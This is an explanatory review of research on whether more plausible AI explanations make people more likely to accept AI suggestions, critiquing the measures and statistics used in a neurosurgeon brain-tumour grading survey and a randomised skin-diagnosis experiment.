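# Explanation plausibility and the acceptance of AI suggestions

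## Explanation plausibility, acceptance and what a monotone relation would mean

Many AI systems that help people make decisions explain each suggestion. For example, a doctor reads a chest X-ray and writes down "no pneumonia". The AI then suggests pneumonia and shows a heatmap, a copy of the X-ray with colour over the parts that most influenced its output. Most of the colour lies on a hazy patch low in the left lung. The doctor looks again and gives a final diagnosis, either the original one or the AI's.

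The plausibility of an explanation is how convincing or reasonable a person judges it to be, given what they already know. The doctor might give this heatmap 8 out of 10, because pneumonia often shows up as that sort of patch. A heatmap that highlights the shoulder blade might get a 2. One would expect doctors to switch to the AI's answer more often after an 8 than after a 2. A stronger claim is that the relation is monotone, meaning that the probability of acceptance never falls as plausibility rises.

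In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) rely on the stronger idea. XAI is short for explainable AI, the field that builds and tests such explanations. One of their theorems assumes a monotone relation and gives conditions under which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. In practice, if raising plausibility never lowers acceptance, designers who make explanations more plausible will keep or increase the number of suggestions people follow, including wrong ones.

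### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) paper on text-processing systems, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility "refers to how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the AI's output.

An explanation can be plausible but not faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a program trained on human-written justifications to justify a model's outputs. It learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in its training requires its justifications to reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give this judge,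 who will take it for the model's real reasoning.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the X-ray model has learned to spot the label of the portable scanner that staff wheel to the beds of very ill patients, and answers "pneumonia" whenever the label is there. A heatmap that highlighted only the label would be faithful, but no doctor would find it plausible. The doctor also could not tell whether the model or the heatmap method had gone wrong. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, collects several warnings of this kind. One is that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that has no access to the model and only traces outlines, which can look like a sensible explanation to someone who expects one.

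This separation simplifies the study of acceptance, because the doctor sees only the screen and faithfulness can influence the decision only through something visible there. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since people who understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would perform well with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

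Calling a plausible explanation "convincing" leaves open what it convinces people of. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some authors use "persuasiveness" for the same property. If a persuasive explanation is one that gets people to accept the suggestion, then acceptance rises with plausibility by definition. The relation can be tested only if people judge the explanation itself, for example by whether the colour lies where a sign of pneumonia would be, and researchers record the decision about the suggestion separately.

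### Two ways to measure plausibility

Researchers either ask people to rate explanations or compare the explanations with ones people produced. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, criticize both practices in their current form.

Plausibility ratings depend on the reader as well as the explanation. In their medical example, a lay reader finds an explanation full of technical terms convincing, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning and rates it lower. An acceptance curve for novices may therefore differ from one for specialists.

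Ratings also depend on the question asked. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts rated several types of AI-generated argument for a diagnosis, and found arguments that pointed to the features behind the diagnosis most plausible. But most of the experts gave every type low scores when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague. An expert can evidently find an explanation reasonable without thinking it good enough to repeat, and it is unclear which of these judgements should track acceptance.

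Comparing an AI's explanations with human ones requires no rater at the time of the test. People mark the words or image regions they consider important beforehand, and a program then computes how much the AI's highlighted features overlap with them. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text models, borrows the central measure, intersection over union, from computer vision. This is the number of features that both the person and the AI picked, divided by the number that at least one of them picked.

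For example, in the sentence "The patient reports sharp chest pain when breathing", a person might mark four words, "chest pain when breathing", while the AI's explanation highlights five, "reports sharp chest pain when". The two selections share three words and together cover six.

- Intersection over union is 3/6 = 0.5.
- Precision, the share of the AI's highlighted words that the person also marked, is 3/5 = 0.6.
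- Recall, the share of the person's words that the AI found, is 3/4 = 0.75.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), which comes to 0.67.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports such scores as plausibility. It also converts intersection over union (IoU) into an F1 score with the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which again gives 0.67 here. For a single text, this conversion always gives the same number as computing F1 directly. Under the ERASER convention, an explanation counts as a match only if its IoU is more than 0.5, so the same five highlighted words, which score 0.5 on IoU and 0.67 on F1, score 0.

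None of these figures is a human judgement of the explanation. The AI missed "breathing", which a doctor may well consider the most telling word in the sentence, but the formula penalises this no more than missing "when". Such scores can reasonably be called computed plausibility and treated as a stand-in for human judgements. Authors often switch between the two. *HateXplain* (2020), a widely known collection of annotated hate speech, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, then measures it as overlap with the annotators' words.

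Automatic plausibility scores are least reliable when the AI is wrong, which is also when accepting its suggestion does harm. Annotators mark evidence for the correct answer, so when the AI gives a different answer, the program compares an explanation of one answer with the evidence for another. *UNIREX* (2021), which presents a method for training models to extract explanations, gives this problem as its reason for also running studies with people. Five annotators worked through explanations for 50 film-review sentences, and the paper cites one competing method as an example of how misleading automatic plausibility scores can be. With images, the score can instead be too high. An outline around a tumour doesn't show its type, so a heatmap that covers the tumour scores well whichever type the AI names.

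A single human reference is also less reliable than it seems. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that annotators of hate speech give different labels and reasons depending on their backgrounds and values, so scoring against one person's marks means counting every other reading as an error.

Beyond these two measurements, the word has several more meanings in the literature:

- In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), an explanation consists of excerpts from a text, and it is plausible if a person can work out the correct label from the excerpts alone and finds them readable.
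- For counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the AI's answer, *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses "plausible" for changed inputs that resemble many real cases in the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) observes that methods disagree even here: some designers equate plausibility with closeness to the original input, others with being typical of the domain.
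- Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, have people rate the plausibility of an answer, with or without an argument for it. The argument itself gets no rating.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the automatic measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, 12 of them under plausibility. One group measures how well a neural network can reconstruct a counterfactual, and another measures how much several counterfactuals differ from one another. A finding that "plausibility" is associated with some outcome may therefore have no bearing on whether people accept suggestions. The direct evidence comes from studies in which the decision-maker also rates the explanation, or in which researchers have checked with similar people that one explanation is more convincing than another.

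### Acceptance, agreement and switching

Acceptance is just as easy to mismeasure. A user accepts an AI's suggestion when they adopt it as their final decision because the AI suggested it. Nobody can observe this causal link, but a study can record agreement, where the final decision matches the suggestion for whatever reason, and switching, where the user first decides differently from the AI and then changes to its answer.

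Suppose the AI suggests pneumonia. With two possible diagnoses, four things can happen.

| Initial decision | AI suggestion | Final decision | Agreement | Switching | Did the doctor accept the suggestion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Yes | No | Unknown: the doctor already held this view |
| No pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| No pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | No | No | No |
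| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | No | No | No: the doctor moved away from it |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a longer version with eight rows because it also separates right suggestions from wrong ones. Only the longer version shows overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the two observable quantities. The agreement fraction is the number of final decisions that match the AI's, divided by the total number of decisions. The switch fraction is the number of switches to the AI's answer, divided by the number of cases in which the user initially disagreed with it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also restricts reliance to cases of initial disagreement. It defines reliance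 as the probability that the final decision equals the AI's recommendation, given that the person's own recommendation was different, and states that the level of reliance is undefined when the two recommendations match.

Agreement overstates acceptance because it counts people who already held the AI's view. Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays and matches the AI on 80 of them before seeing its answers, then switches to the AI's answer on 5 of the other 20. The agreement fraction is 85%, and the switch fraction is 25%. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports similar gaps among people who received advice from several AIs at once. On one task, when the AIs all gave the same advice, the average agreement fraction was 0.94 and the average switch fraction was 0.67. In one of the conditions where the AIs were divided, the figures were 0.67 and 0.21.

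Agreement overstates acceptance by an amount that varies with plausibility, so higher agreement on plausible heatmaps doesn't show that acceptance is higher too. Doctors tend to find a heatmap plausible when it points at what they had already noticed, and in those cases they and the AI will usually have agreed beforehand. Suppose a doctor at first disagrees with the AI on 40 of 100 cases with implausible heatmaps and 10 of 100 with plausible ones, then switches in one disagreement out of five in both groups. Agreement is then 60 + 8 = 68% for implausible heatmaps and 90 + 2 = 92% for plausible ones, even though plausibility has not made the doctor any readier to switch. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, who had only agreement to work with, call it a "weak indicator" of acceptance.

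Switching is the better measure, but it can overcount or undercount the AI's influence. A doctor who takes a second look may change their mind without any help from the AI, and when there are only two options, every change of mind after a disagreement is a switch to the AI's answer. A doctor who was about to abandon a diagnosis but keeps it because the AI gave the same one has been influenced without switching. Switching also can't be measured in studies that show the suggestion from the beginning, though Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments asked for a decision first.

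When a study has no record of people's initial decisions, researchers can use a control group to estimate acceptance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the AI's advice with others who judged the same cases without it. If 60% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case and only 45% of the advised group do, disagreement has fallen by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%. The method sets the rate to zero when the whole control group already agrees with the AI, and also when advised people move away from the AI's answer. These zeros may be harmless when comparing right and wrong advice, which is the paper's purpose, but they could distort a curve of acceptance against plausibility. If the most plausible explanations tend to accompany easy cases, the zeros for unanimous cases could create a false dip at that end of the curve. Setting negative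 movement to zero would also hide a real dip if some explanations put people off.

For decisions that are numbers, such as a dose or a probability, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure, as a fraction of the gap between that figure and their initial one. A doctor who starts at 40 mg, sees the AI suggest 60 mg and settles on 50 mg has a weight of advice of 0.5.

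### Four claims of increasing strength

"People accept suggestions more often when the explanation is plausible" can mean at least four things.

1. Accepted suggestions have more plausible explanations on average than rejected ones. To test this, a researcher collects a plausibility rating and a decision for each case, divides the cases into accepted and rejected, and compares the ratings of the two groups.
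2. Acceptance correlates with plausibility. The data can be the same, but the researcher estimates how strongly acceptance goes with plausibility over the whole scale, for instance with a correlation coefficient or a regression.
3. The acceptance curve never falls at any level. This needs at least three levels of plausibility with enough cases at each, and an estimate of the acceptance rate level by level.
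4. Raising plausibility for the same person and the same case never lowers acceptance. This is a claim about cause and effect. It needs random assignment of three or more levels of plausibility to the same suggestions.

When acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, it correlates positively with plausibility exactly when the accepted cases have a higher average plausibility than the rejected ones. The correlation therefore adds information about the strength of the relation, but not its direction, to what the averages already show. It is more informative when acceptance is measured in degrees, as with weight of advice, or when the analysis examines how each person's decisions vary with their own ratings. The claim that acceptance never falls as plausibility rises is much stronger than the claim that the two are positively correlated.

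An example with invented numbers shows how large. There are five levels of plausibility and 100 cases at each.

| Plausibility level | Accepted | Rejected | Best-fitting curve that never falls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 92.3 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 92 | 8 | 92.3 |

The 417 accepted cases have an average level of (60 × 1 + 80 × 2 + 95 × 3 + 90 × 4 + 92 × 5) / 417 = 3.18, and the 83 rejected cases average 2.11. The correlation between level and acceptance is 0.28, far more than chance would produce with 500 cases. But the curve is not monotone, because acceptance falls from 95% to 90% between levels three and four. This fall hardly affects the difference in averages, most of which comes from the bottom of the scale, where rejections are common. Jin, Li and Hamarneh's theorem assumes a curve that never falls. Their main supporting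 test, on neurosurgeons' decisions, compares the average plausibility of two groups, so these invented data would easily pass it despite the fall.

An experiment with only two plausibility levels would also miss the fall in acceptance, unless it happened to pick a pair in which the more plausible level had the lower acceptance rate. Comparing levels one and five gives acceptance rates of 60% and 92%, and comparing levels two and four gives 80% and 90%. Both results look like support for a monotone relation.

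Two statistical tools suit three or more levels. A trend test checks whether acceptance rises overall as the level goes up. It has good power to detect a steady rise but does not detect dips, so the numbers above still give a very strong upward trend (a z-score of about 6.3, where 2 is already unusual). Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, shown in the last column of the table. It averages neighbouring levels that are out of order. Levels three and four average 92.5%, which is still above the 92% at level five, so all three merge at 92.3%. A researcher can then test whether the observed rates differ from this curve by more than chance would explain.

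The five-point fall in acceptance from level three to level four could be due to chance. If the true acceptance rates were equal, samples of 100 would differ by five points or more about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 2. It would be correct to report "no significant violation of monotonicity" from these data, but that result would be only weak evidence that the relation is monotone. With 1,000 cases per level and the same percentages, chance would no longer be a credible explanation of the fall. Researchers who claim a monotone relation therefore need to report how large a dip their study could have detected.

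The curve discussed so far covers all the people and cases in a study. Testing the claim about the same person and the same case requires an experiment that controls the explanation. The X-ray and the AI's answer stay fixed, and each doctor is randomly shown a heatmap with the colour on the hazy patch, half on it, or on the shoulder blade. Ratings from similar doctors should confirm that the three heatmaps differ in plausibility as intended. Because the heatmaps are assigned at random, a difference in agreement can't be due to easy cases producing both plausible heatmaps and agreement, or to doctors rating a heatmap highly because they already like the answer.

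The experiment measures only the average effect. Suppose a more plausible heatmap leads seven doctors in a hundred to accept a suggestion they would otherwise have rejected, and two others to reject one they would otherwise have accepted. Acceptance rises by five percentage points, yet the claim that greater plausibility never lowers acceptance is false for those two doctors. Nobody can identify them, because a doctor can see an X-ray for the first time only once, with one heatmap or the other. A fall in the average would therefore refute the claim, but a rise would not prove it.

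An explanation may make people less receptive to the answer it supports. Palta and colleagues took 100 commonsense questions from two existing sets and had people rate the plausibility of a correct and an incorrect answer to each, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some raters also saw an argument for the answer, written by the language model GPT-4o. The argument raised the average rating of incorrect answers by 0.47 points in one set and 0.45 in the other. Correct answers already averaged above 4 without an argument, and with one their average fell by 0.26 and 0.44 points respectively. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read an argument for something obvious wonder why it needs one. Other explanations are possible, since ratings near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier round of data collection. Participants also had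 no AI suggestion to accept or reject. Because nobody rated the arguments themselves, the study shows that adding a supporting argument can lower an answer's rating, but not that a more plausible explanation can do worse than a less plausible one.

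## Thirty-five neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

The most direct evidence on plausibility and acceptance comes from a survey of 35 neurosurgeons in Canada. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had the surgeons grade brain tumours with an AI's help, and recorded their decisions and their ratings of the AI's heatmaps. Two members of that team, Jin and Hamarneh, later reanalysed the data with Li to test whether people accept suggestions more often when the explanation is more plausible.

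### The survey

The tumours were gliomas, which arise from the brain's supporting cells. From an MRI scan, the doctors had to tell whether a glioma was grade IV, the most aggressive kind, or grade II or III. Each doctor had 25 scans to read in random order, and the AI was right about 22 of them (88%). For each scan, the doctor went through four steps:

1. Grade the tumour without help.
2. See the AI's grade and give a second judgement.
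3. Say whether they wanted an explanation, then see the heatmap whatever their answer.
4. Give a final grade, and rate from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

Twenty-nine doctors finished all 25 scans and six stopped early, which left 759 readings with all three judgements. Jin and colleagues made the heatmaps with SmoothGrad, which they chose from 16 methods because it did best on a test of faithfulness. All the doctors saw the same heatmap for a given scan, so more and less plausible heatmaps can be compared only across different scans, or across doctors who judged the same heatmap differently.

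| Stage | Average accuracy | Readings that matched the AI | Changes since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 82.5% | 615 (81.0%) | |
| After the AI's grade | 87.7% | 659 (86.8%) | 44, all to the AI's answer |
| After the heatmap | 88.5% | 662 (87.2%) | 8 to the AI's answer, 5 away from it |

Seeing the AI's grade significantly improved doctors' accuracy (p = 0.002), but seeing the heatmap did not (p = 0.35). After seeing the AI's grade, doctors changed their minds only if they had disagreed with it, which they did in 44 of 144 disagreements, a switch fraction of 31%. They were already fairly selective before seeing any explanation, switching in 38% of disagreements when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. After seeing the heatmap, they switched in only 8 of the 100 remaining disagreements.

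### Ratings in agreement and disagreement

The reanalysis appears in the June 2024 and May 2025 versions of *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* It groups the 744 readings that have a heatmap rating by whether the doctor's final grade matched the AI's.

| Final grade | Readings | Mean rating | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 649 | 6.45 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
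| Different | 95 | 3.82 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

A Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by the ranks of their values, gives U = 46,533 and p = 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing U by the 649 × 95 = 61,655 possible pairs of an agreeing and a disagreeing reading gives 0.75, so the agreeing reading has the higher rating in about 75% of pairs, counting ties as half.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh also estimate the causal effect of a heatmap's plausibility on whether doctors agree with the AI. They count a heatmap as plausible if the doctor rated it above 5, and use logistic regression to adjust for how easy each scan was, measured by the doctors' average accuracy on it. The estimated probability of agreement is 94% with a plausible heatmap and 77% with an implausible one, a difference of 17 percentage points.

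Based on these results, they conjecture that the relation is monotone, as their theorem requires. But a difference in average ratings between two groups supports only the weakest of the four claims set out earlier, and the regression has only two levels of plausibility.

The quartiles give a rough estimate of how agreement varied with the rating. About a quarter of the agreeing readings (162) had ratings of 5 or less, as did three quarters of the disagreeing ones (71). Agreement was therefore about 162 / (162 + 71) = 70% at ratings of 5 or less and about 487 / (487 + 24) = 95% at higher ratings. The first figure could be too low, because the lower quartile would still be 5 if many more of the agreeing readings had a rating of exactly 5. Their median was 7, so at most about half had ratings of 5 or less, which means agreement at those ratings was at most about 82%. The regression's 77% falls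 within this range.

Agreement was clearly more common in the upper half of the scale, but two bins cannot show whether it fell at any point within either half. For example, if the agreeing doctors gave ninety 9s and ninety 10s, and the disagreeing doctors gave one 9 and five 10s, agreement would fall from 99% at a rating of 9 to 95% at a rating of 10. The published means and quartiles do not rule this out. Jin, Li and Hamarneh plot a histogram of the ratings in each group but do not estimate the agreement rate at each rating or test the shape of the relationship. They have published their data and code, so others could run these analyses.

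### Agreement before the heatmap appeared

A more basic problem is that the reanalysis mostly relates ratings to decisions that doctors had already made. In 746 of the 759 readings, the doctor's final grade was the same as the one they had given before seeing the heatmap.

The survey's supplement has the data to check how much this matters. It lists the doctors' accuracy on each scan at each stage and the average rating of the scan's heatmap. Where the AI was right, the doctors' rate of agreement with it equals their accuracy, and where it was wrong, agreement is 100% minus accuracy. Grouping the 25 scans by average heatmap rating gives the following rates of agreement.

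| Average heatmap rating | Scans | Doctor alone | After the AI's grade | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 4.1 | 3 | 41% | 53% | 56% |
| 5.1 to 5.7 | 5 | 77% | 83% | 82% |
| 6.1 to 6.4 | 4 | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| 6.5 to 6.9 | 9 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 7.1 to 7.3 | 4 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the final column, agreement rises with plausibility, apart from a small dip in the middle. The heatmaps can't have caused this pattern, because the "doctor alone" column has the same shape, including the dip, and the doctors gave those answers before seeing the AI's answer or the heatmap.

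More likely, easy scans lead to both agreement and plausible heatmaps. The dip isn't evidence against a monotone relation either, because it comes from two hard scans that happened to have heatmaps with average ratings of about 6.1. Fewer than half the doctors initially agreed with the AI on those scans. The lowest-rated heatmap, with an average of 3.1, was for a scan on which 28 of 30 doctors ended up agreeing with the AI.

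Scan averages could hide an effect on individual doctors, since two doctors may see the same heatmap differently. In 100 readings, the doctor still disagreed after seeing the AI's grade, and in 8 of these the doctor then switched. The best test in these data would compare the ratings from those 8 readings with the ratings from the other 92. Neither paper reports this comparison, and with only 8 switches the result would be imprecise.

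The supplement shows that at least seven of the eight switches towards the AI were on scans whose heatmaps had average ratings between 3.9 and 6.9. At least four of the five switches away from it were on scans with averages between 5.1 and 6.6. There is no sign that the switches towards the AI came on the scans whose heatmaps other doctors found most plausible, though the numbers are tiny.

The survey may also underestimate the effect of a heatmap. Jin and colleagues point out that doctors who have already given an answer twice may be reluctant to change it the third time, an effect known as anchoring. They suggest comparing two orders, explanation first and prediction first. If doctors saw the heatmap together with the AI's grade, it might influence some of the 44 switches that they made before seeing it in this survey. The lack of changes after the heatmap is therefore weak evidence that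 plausibility has no effect, but it does mean that the difference in ratings between the agreeing and disagreeing groups mostly has some other cause.

### The adjustment for difficulty

The regression is meant to account for easy scans, but it measures easiness by accuracy, which is a poor guide to agreement when the AI is wrong. On two scans, the AI missed a grade IV tumour that 83% of the doctors recognised on their own. That accuracy is about average, so the regression would predict little unusual disagreement on these scans. Yet doctors ended up disagreeing with the AI in 43 of the 60 readings of them, accounting for 44% of all final disagreements in the survey.

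The heatmaps for both scans had below-average ratings (5.1 and 4.1). The regression is therefore likely to attribute to implausible heatmaps some disagreements that arose because the doctors had read the scan correctly. On the third scan that the AI got wrong, the error runs the other way. All 29 doctors agreed with the AI that the tumour was grade IV, and according to the dataset all of them were wrong, so a scan with perfect agreement counts as the hardest of all. (Jin and colleagues suspect that the dataset's label may be the mistake.)

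A better control would be the share of doctors who gave the AI's answer before seeing it, or whether each doctor had done so, both of which the survey recorded.

### Differences between doctors

The 744 readings come from 35 doctors and 25 scans, and five scans account for 83 of the 97 final disagreements. The Mann–Whitney test treats the readings as independent, so its p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ greatly overstates the evidence, even if the direction of the difference is right.

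The doctors also used the rating scale very differently. One gave every heatmap a 10, while three had averages below 1.5. Among the 29 who finished, more than half of the variance in ratings comes from differences between doctors' average ratings. The three harshest raters found almost every heatmap implausible but still agreed with the AI most of the time. Their accuracy scores imply that at least 60 of their 75 final grades matched its answers.

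Among those who finished, the residents and fellows, who are still in training, gave the heatmaps an average rating of 6.7, and the attending neurosurgeons, who are fully qualified, gave them 5.1. After seeing the AI's grade, the trainees switched in 37 of 100 disagreements and the attendings in 7 of 44 (16%). Pooling the two groups would therefore associate higher ratings with more switching even if no doctor paid attention to the heatmap.

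An analysis could deal with this by comparing each doctor's readings with that doctor's other readings. A mixed-effects model, which gives every doctor and every scan its own baseline, would do this and also produce a realistic margin of error. The margin would probably be wide because there were so few switches after the heatmap.

### Does agreement understate the effect?

Jin, Li and Hamarneh recommend that future studies ask people directly whether they accepted the suggestion, but they argue that relying on agreement works against their hypothesis. They reason that every doctor who disagreed with the suggestion rejected it, while the agreeing group includes both doctors who accepted it and doctors who ignored it and came to the same answer. If those who ignored it rated heatmaps the way disagreeing doctors did, they would lower the agreeing group's average, and the true gap between acceptance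 and rejection would be larger than the one observed.

The argument depends on that "if". They write that the study's design could not separate the two kinds of agreement, but the doctors' first judgements largely separate them. Of the 649 agreeing readings, only about 50 followed a switch. In the other 600 or so, the doctor had given the AI's answer before seeing it. If those 600 had the same average rating as the disagreeing readings, 3.82, the remaining 50 would need an average of about 38 to bring the whole group up to 6.45, which is impossible because the scale stops at 10.

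Acceptance here means adopting an answer because the AI suggested it. The argument would hold if most of the 600 were counted as acceptances on the grounds that these doctors were happy with the AI's answer, but that would change the definition.

Doctors who had already reached the AI's answer are more likely to have given high ratings. If their average was 6.6, the 50 or so switches would average about 4.7, less than a point above the rejections. The observed gap is 2.6 points, so agreement would greatly overstate the effect. Nobody has published the average rating for the switches alone, so the size of the bias is unknown, but it is more likely to favour the hypothesis than to work against it.

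### What the ratings measured

Doctors rated each heatmap in the same step as they gave their final grade. Deciding that the AI was right may therefore have led them to rate its heatmap as more plausible, rather than the other way round. The wording of the question encourages this, because doctors rated how well the highlighted area matched their "clinical judgment", which they could take to include the grade itself.

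Many of the doctors also had little interest in the explanations they were rating. Two thirds wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never wanted one. They were more likely to ask for one when they disagreed with the AI. Ratings from doctors who agreed with the AI may therefore often reflect a quick look at an explanation they did not need.

Five neurosurgeons also gave interviews, and all five said that heatmaps were most useful when they and the AI disagreed. Their accounts generally support the idea that an implausible heatmap makes doctors less willing to accept the AI's suggestion. One said that he would not trust even a correct prediction if the heatmap's colour lay outside the tumour. Another disagreed with the AI twice and kept his own answer both times because he found the heatmaps useless. A third changed his mind after a heatmap drew his attention to areas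 he had not considered.

One interviewee described a habit that does not easily fit a monotone relation between plausibility and acceptance. When a heatmap highlighted features he already considered important but the AI's grade differed from his, he "typically stuck with" his own opinion. When it highlighted something he had missed, he reconsidered and often changed his answer.

The heatmap that best matches this doctor's own reading gives him no new reason to switch. One that shows a second tumour he overlooked matches his first impression less well but may change his mind. If he rated heatmaps by that first impression, switching could be most common somewhere below the top of the scale. If he rated them after looking again, he might give the helpful heatmap a 10, and the dip would disappear. We can't tell from the survey which he did, because it has only one rating per heatmap, given at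 the end. In an experiment, researchers could ask for a rating before the doctor reconsiders the grade, and separately ask whether the heatmap revealed anything new.

The interviews also show why trust in one suggestion should be distinguished from trust in the system. The doctor who objected to colour outside the tumour said such heatmaps lowered his trust in the model's decision but made him more confident in explainable AI, because he could see when it was wrong. In the survey, doctors' average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they had worked through the scans and heatmaps. Their trust in the system could evidently stay level even though they found some heatmaps convincing and others absurd.

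### The earlier studies cited in support

Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite two earlier experiments for the premise that plausible explanations increase trust in individual suggestions. Neither varied plausibility as such.

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, observed health professionals using a prototype to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. Some explanations set out the facts behind a diagnosis more fully than others. Fuller explanations increased trust but also led to overreliance, while less detailed ones made participants doubt the system and rely too much on themselves. More detail may well make an explanation more convincing, but it also gives an expert more to object to. Because the study compared amounts of detail, its relevance to plausibility depends on how participants judged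 the extra detail.

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani and colleagues (2020) had participants review videos using a system that recognises activities, and varied how accurate its explanations were. People agreed with the system less often when its explanations were inaccurate than when they were accurate or when there were none. The inaccurate explanations were probably less plausible too, since someone who can watch the video will often notice when an explanation points to the wrong thing. Because the researchers controlled the explanations, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than the neurosurgeons' ratings. It shows that bad explanations reduce agreement, but not whether agreement keeps rising as reasonable explanations become more convincing.

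## Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

The neurosurgeons all saw the same heatmap for a given scan. In a larger study of skin diagnosis, researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of explanation, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. The study first appeared as a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) quotes accuracy figures from the published article, and the main ones match those in the preprint.

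### Two tasks and four kinds of assistance

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. Each person saw 12 photographs, chosen so that the AI was right about 10 and wrong about two.

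In the second, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They also saw 12 photographs, but had to type in the three diagnoses they thought most likely, out of hundreds of possible skin diseases. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. A separate group of 320 medical students did the same task.

Each participant received one of four kinds of assistance:

- **Prediction only:** the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was.
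- **Heatmap:** the prediction, plus a heatmap of the photograph.
- **Similar images:** the prediction, plus three photographs of other patients with the diagnosis the AI had given.
- **Text:** the prediction, plus a few bullet points of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

GPT-4V received the photograph, the first model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and an instruction to explain the reason for it. Its explanations had no connection to how the first model had reached the diagnosis, so they could easily be plausible without being faithful.

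Half the participants diagnosed each photograph unaided, then saw the AI's output and answered again. The other half saw the AI's output from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the output hidden. The four kinds of assistance and two orders made eight groups, each with about 78 lay people and 19 physicians. All the comparisons with unaided accuracy come from the participants who answered unaided first.

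### Lay people moved towards the AI's answer

Lay people were right about 69.7% of the photographs without help and 75.8% with the AI. The change depended on the kind of assistance and on whether the AI was right.

| Assistance | Change in accuracy, AI right (points) | Change in accuracy, AI wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
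| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these figures also show how agreement with the AI changed. Anyone whose answer became right when the AI was right, or wrong when the AI was wrong, had switched to the AI's answer. Text raised agreement by 13.4 points for right suggestions and 21.1 for wrong ones, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 for the prediction alone. These changes equal the switches towards the AI minus the switches away from it, so unlike the neurosurgeons' final agreement, they exclude cases in which people agreed with the AI all along.

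It is less certain that text made the difference. After adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimate that text added 5.1 points to the gain from right suggestions (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 12.6) and 6.2 points to the loss from wrong ones (−1.3 to 13.7). Neither difference is statistically significant, but their sum, 11.3 points, is (p = 0.032). The sum is more relevant here because it measures extra movement towards the AI whether or not the AI was right. However, the same analysis also compared two other explanations, heatmaps and similar images, with the prediction alone. Multiplying the p-value by three, the simplest correction for three comparisons, gives about 0.10, which is not significant.

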